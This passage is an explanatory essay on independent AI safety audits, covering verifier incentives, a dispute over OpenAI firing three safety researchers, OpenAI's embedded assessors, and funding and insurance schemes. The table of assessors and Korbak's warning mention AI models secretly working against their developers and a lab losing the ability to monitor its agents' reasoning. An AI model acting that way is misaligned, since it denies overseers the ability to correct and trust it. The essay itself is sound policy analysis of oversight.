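In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares these verifiers with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans together and paid an agency to rate the package. If one agency refused the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. A strict agency therefore lost business immediately. The penalties for being too generous came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival. These agencies also had government certification.

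Scholl expects verifiers to meet the government's minimum standard and otherwise compete on speed and cost. Customers might not stop this, because a company that buys an AI system may not bear most of the harm it causes. People who buy a building, by contrast, want strict fire rules because they could lose the building.

The threat of losing a licence is the supporters' main safeguard, and it is weak if the regulator has to wait for a disaster. Suppose a verifier would earn $2 million for approving a weak system and lose $100 million if it lost its licence. If the weakness has a 1% chance of becoming visible in time for the regulator to act, the expected penalty is only $1 million, so approval is still profitable. But if the regulator repeats some assessments at random and has a 10% chance of exposing the poor work, the expected penalty rises to $10 million. Scholl's objection is therefore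 strongest against schemes in which nobody checks the verifiers until something goes wrong.

A company that can choose among verifiers may mislead the public even when every verifier is honest. Suppose each verifier independently has a 20% chance of missing a serious weakness. A company that hires four and publishes only the best result has a 59% chance of getting a clean report on an unsafe system.

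Assigning verifiers at random would prevent this. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that supporters rely on to improve the tests. That seems too pessimistic, because the regulator could give more assignments to verifiers that do well at finding planted faults. Verifiers would then compete to find problems rather than to please developers.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". On 22 September, OpenAI published the principles it wanted assessors to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these included giving the company time to fix problems before assessors' findings are published.

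Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that all three thought OpenAI's stated reasons were a pretext.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. In a post printed in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed OpenAI had really dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking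 too much to outside safety organisations, and denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI gave a different account on 9 October, in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. They also said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in their public letter, but gave no details, saying that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns, and said the company was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

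Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation. A company has to be able to punish real leaks, or it won't let assessors see anything sensitive. But employees who don't know what counted as a leak have a reason to tell assessors less, even if OpenAI's account is accurate. The company could reduce this problem by publishing clear rules on what staff may discuss with an assessor.

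### Embedded, with conditions

On 16 November, OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work.

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether selected models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| Goodfire | Models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems |
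| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss, and how to improve them |

Some of this work overlaps, but it isn't replication, because each assessor has a different task. Goodfire is also helping OpenAI improve its models, so it would be less independent if it later had to judge whether those improvements worked.

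OpenAI says it is giving the assessors "deep access", including to source code, unreleased versions of models and monitoring systems. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the access was very narrow. Only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read staff's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

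This restriction could matter more than a missing document, because an employee may know about a problem that nobody has written down. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge. He thought it might satisfy the White House accord, which asks for less.

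OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also covers conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. Delaying publication is reasonable if an assessor has found a security flaw that attackers could use. Without a fixed deadline, however, the company could delay a report until it no longer matters, perhaps because a newer model has replaced the one assessed.

In their letter, the researchers ask for evaluators to have full editorial control. An opinion column in Financial Express suggests a compromise: the company may correct facts and point out dangerous details, but an independent security reviewer decides what to withhold. The published report would still give the assessor's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement with the company. Readers would then at least know about any such dispute, which they could not learn from a report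 the company had blocked.

### Who else could pay

Paying assessors from a common fund could reduce their dependence on the companies they assess. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading AI company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at the spending levels in the paper. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would move to a different company after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

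Siegel-Singh also favours pooling money from companies and governments, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Pooling would prevent a company from choosing a lenient assessor or refusing to pay a strict one. But assessors would still depend on the company for access, and contributors to a voluntary fund could leave if they disliked its findings. A law could require companies to contribute and to give access to whichever assessor the fund chose.

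A public body could employ assessors or supervise private ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public reviews of audit quality. A public body would not need to please AI companies to stay in business, but it could come under political pressure, as Kramer suspects has happened to the PCAOB. It would be safer if a new government could not easily cut its funding, and if it published enough of its evidence for others to regrade its work.

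Insurers have a more direct reason to be accurate, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Koivula and Tlaie point to a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It grew into the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars and medical devices. Miles Brundage believes insurers could refuse to cover AI companies, or businesses that rely heavily on AI, unless they have an independent audit, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. His institute's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which would benefit if insurers took on this role.

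The comparison with boilers works best for failures that happen often and cause limited damage. The distributor's insurer could learn from many claims how often email agents pay the wrong supplier. It would have no such record for an AI catastrophe, and one fault in a widely used model could cause losses at thousands of customers at once.

Insurers also limit how much they will pay. If a policy covers $100 million and an accident causes $10 billion of damage, the insurer pays for only 1% of the loss. The AI company may not pay for the rest either, unless it is legally liable and has enough money. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want strong liability laws alongside insurance.

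Some insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. An insurer that can exclude the largest losses has little reason to find out how likely they are. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on these requests quickly, and to buy frontier AI only from companies whose insurance explicitly covers AI risks.
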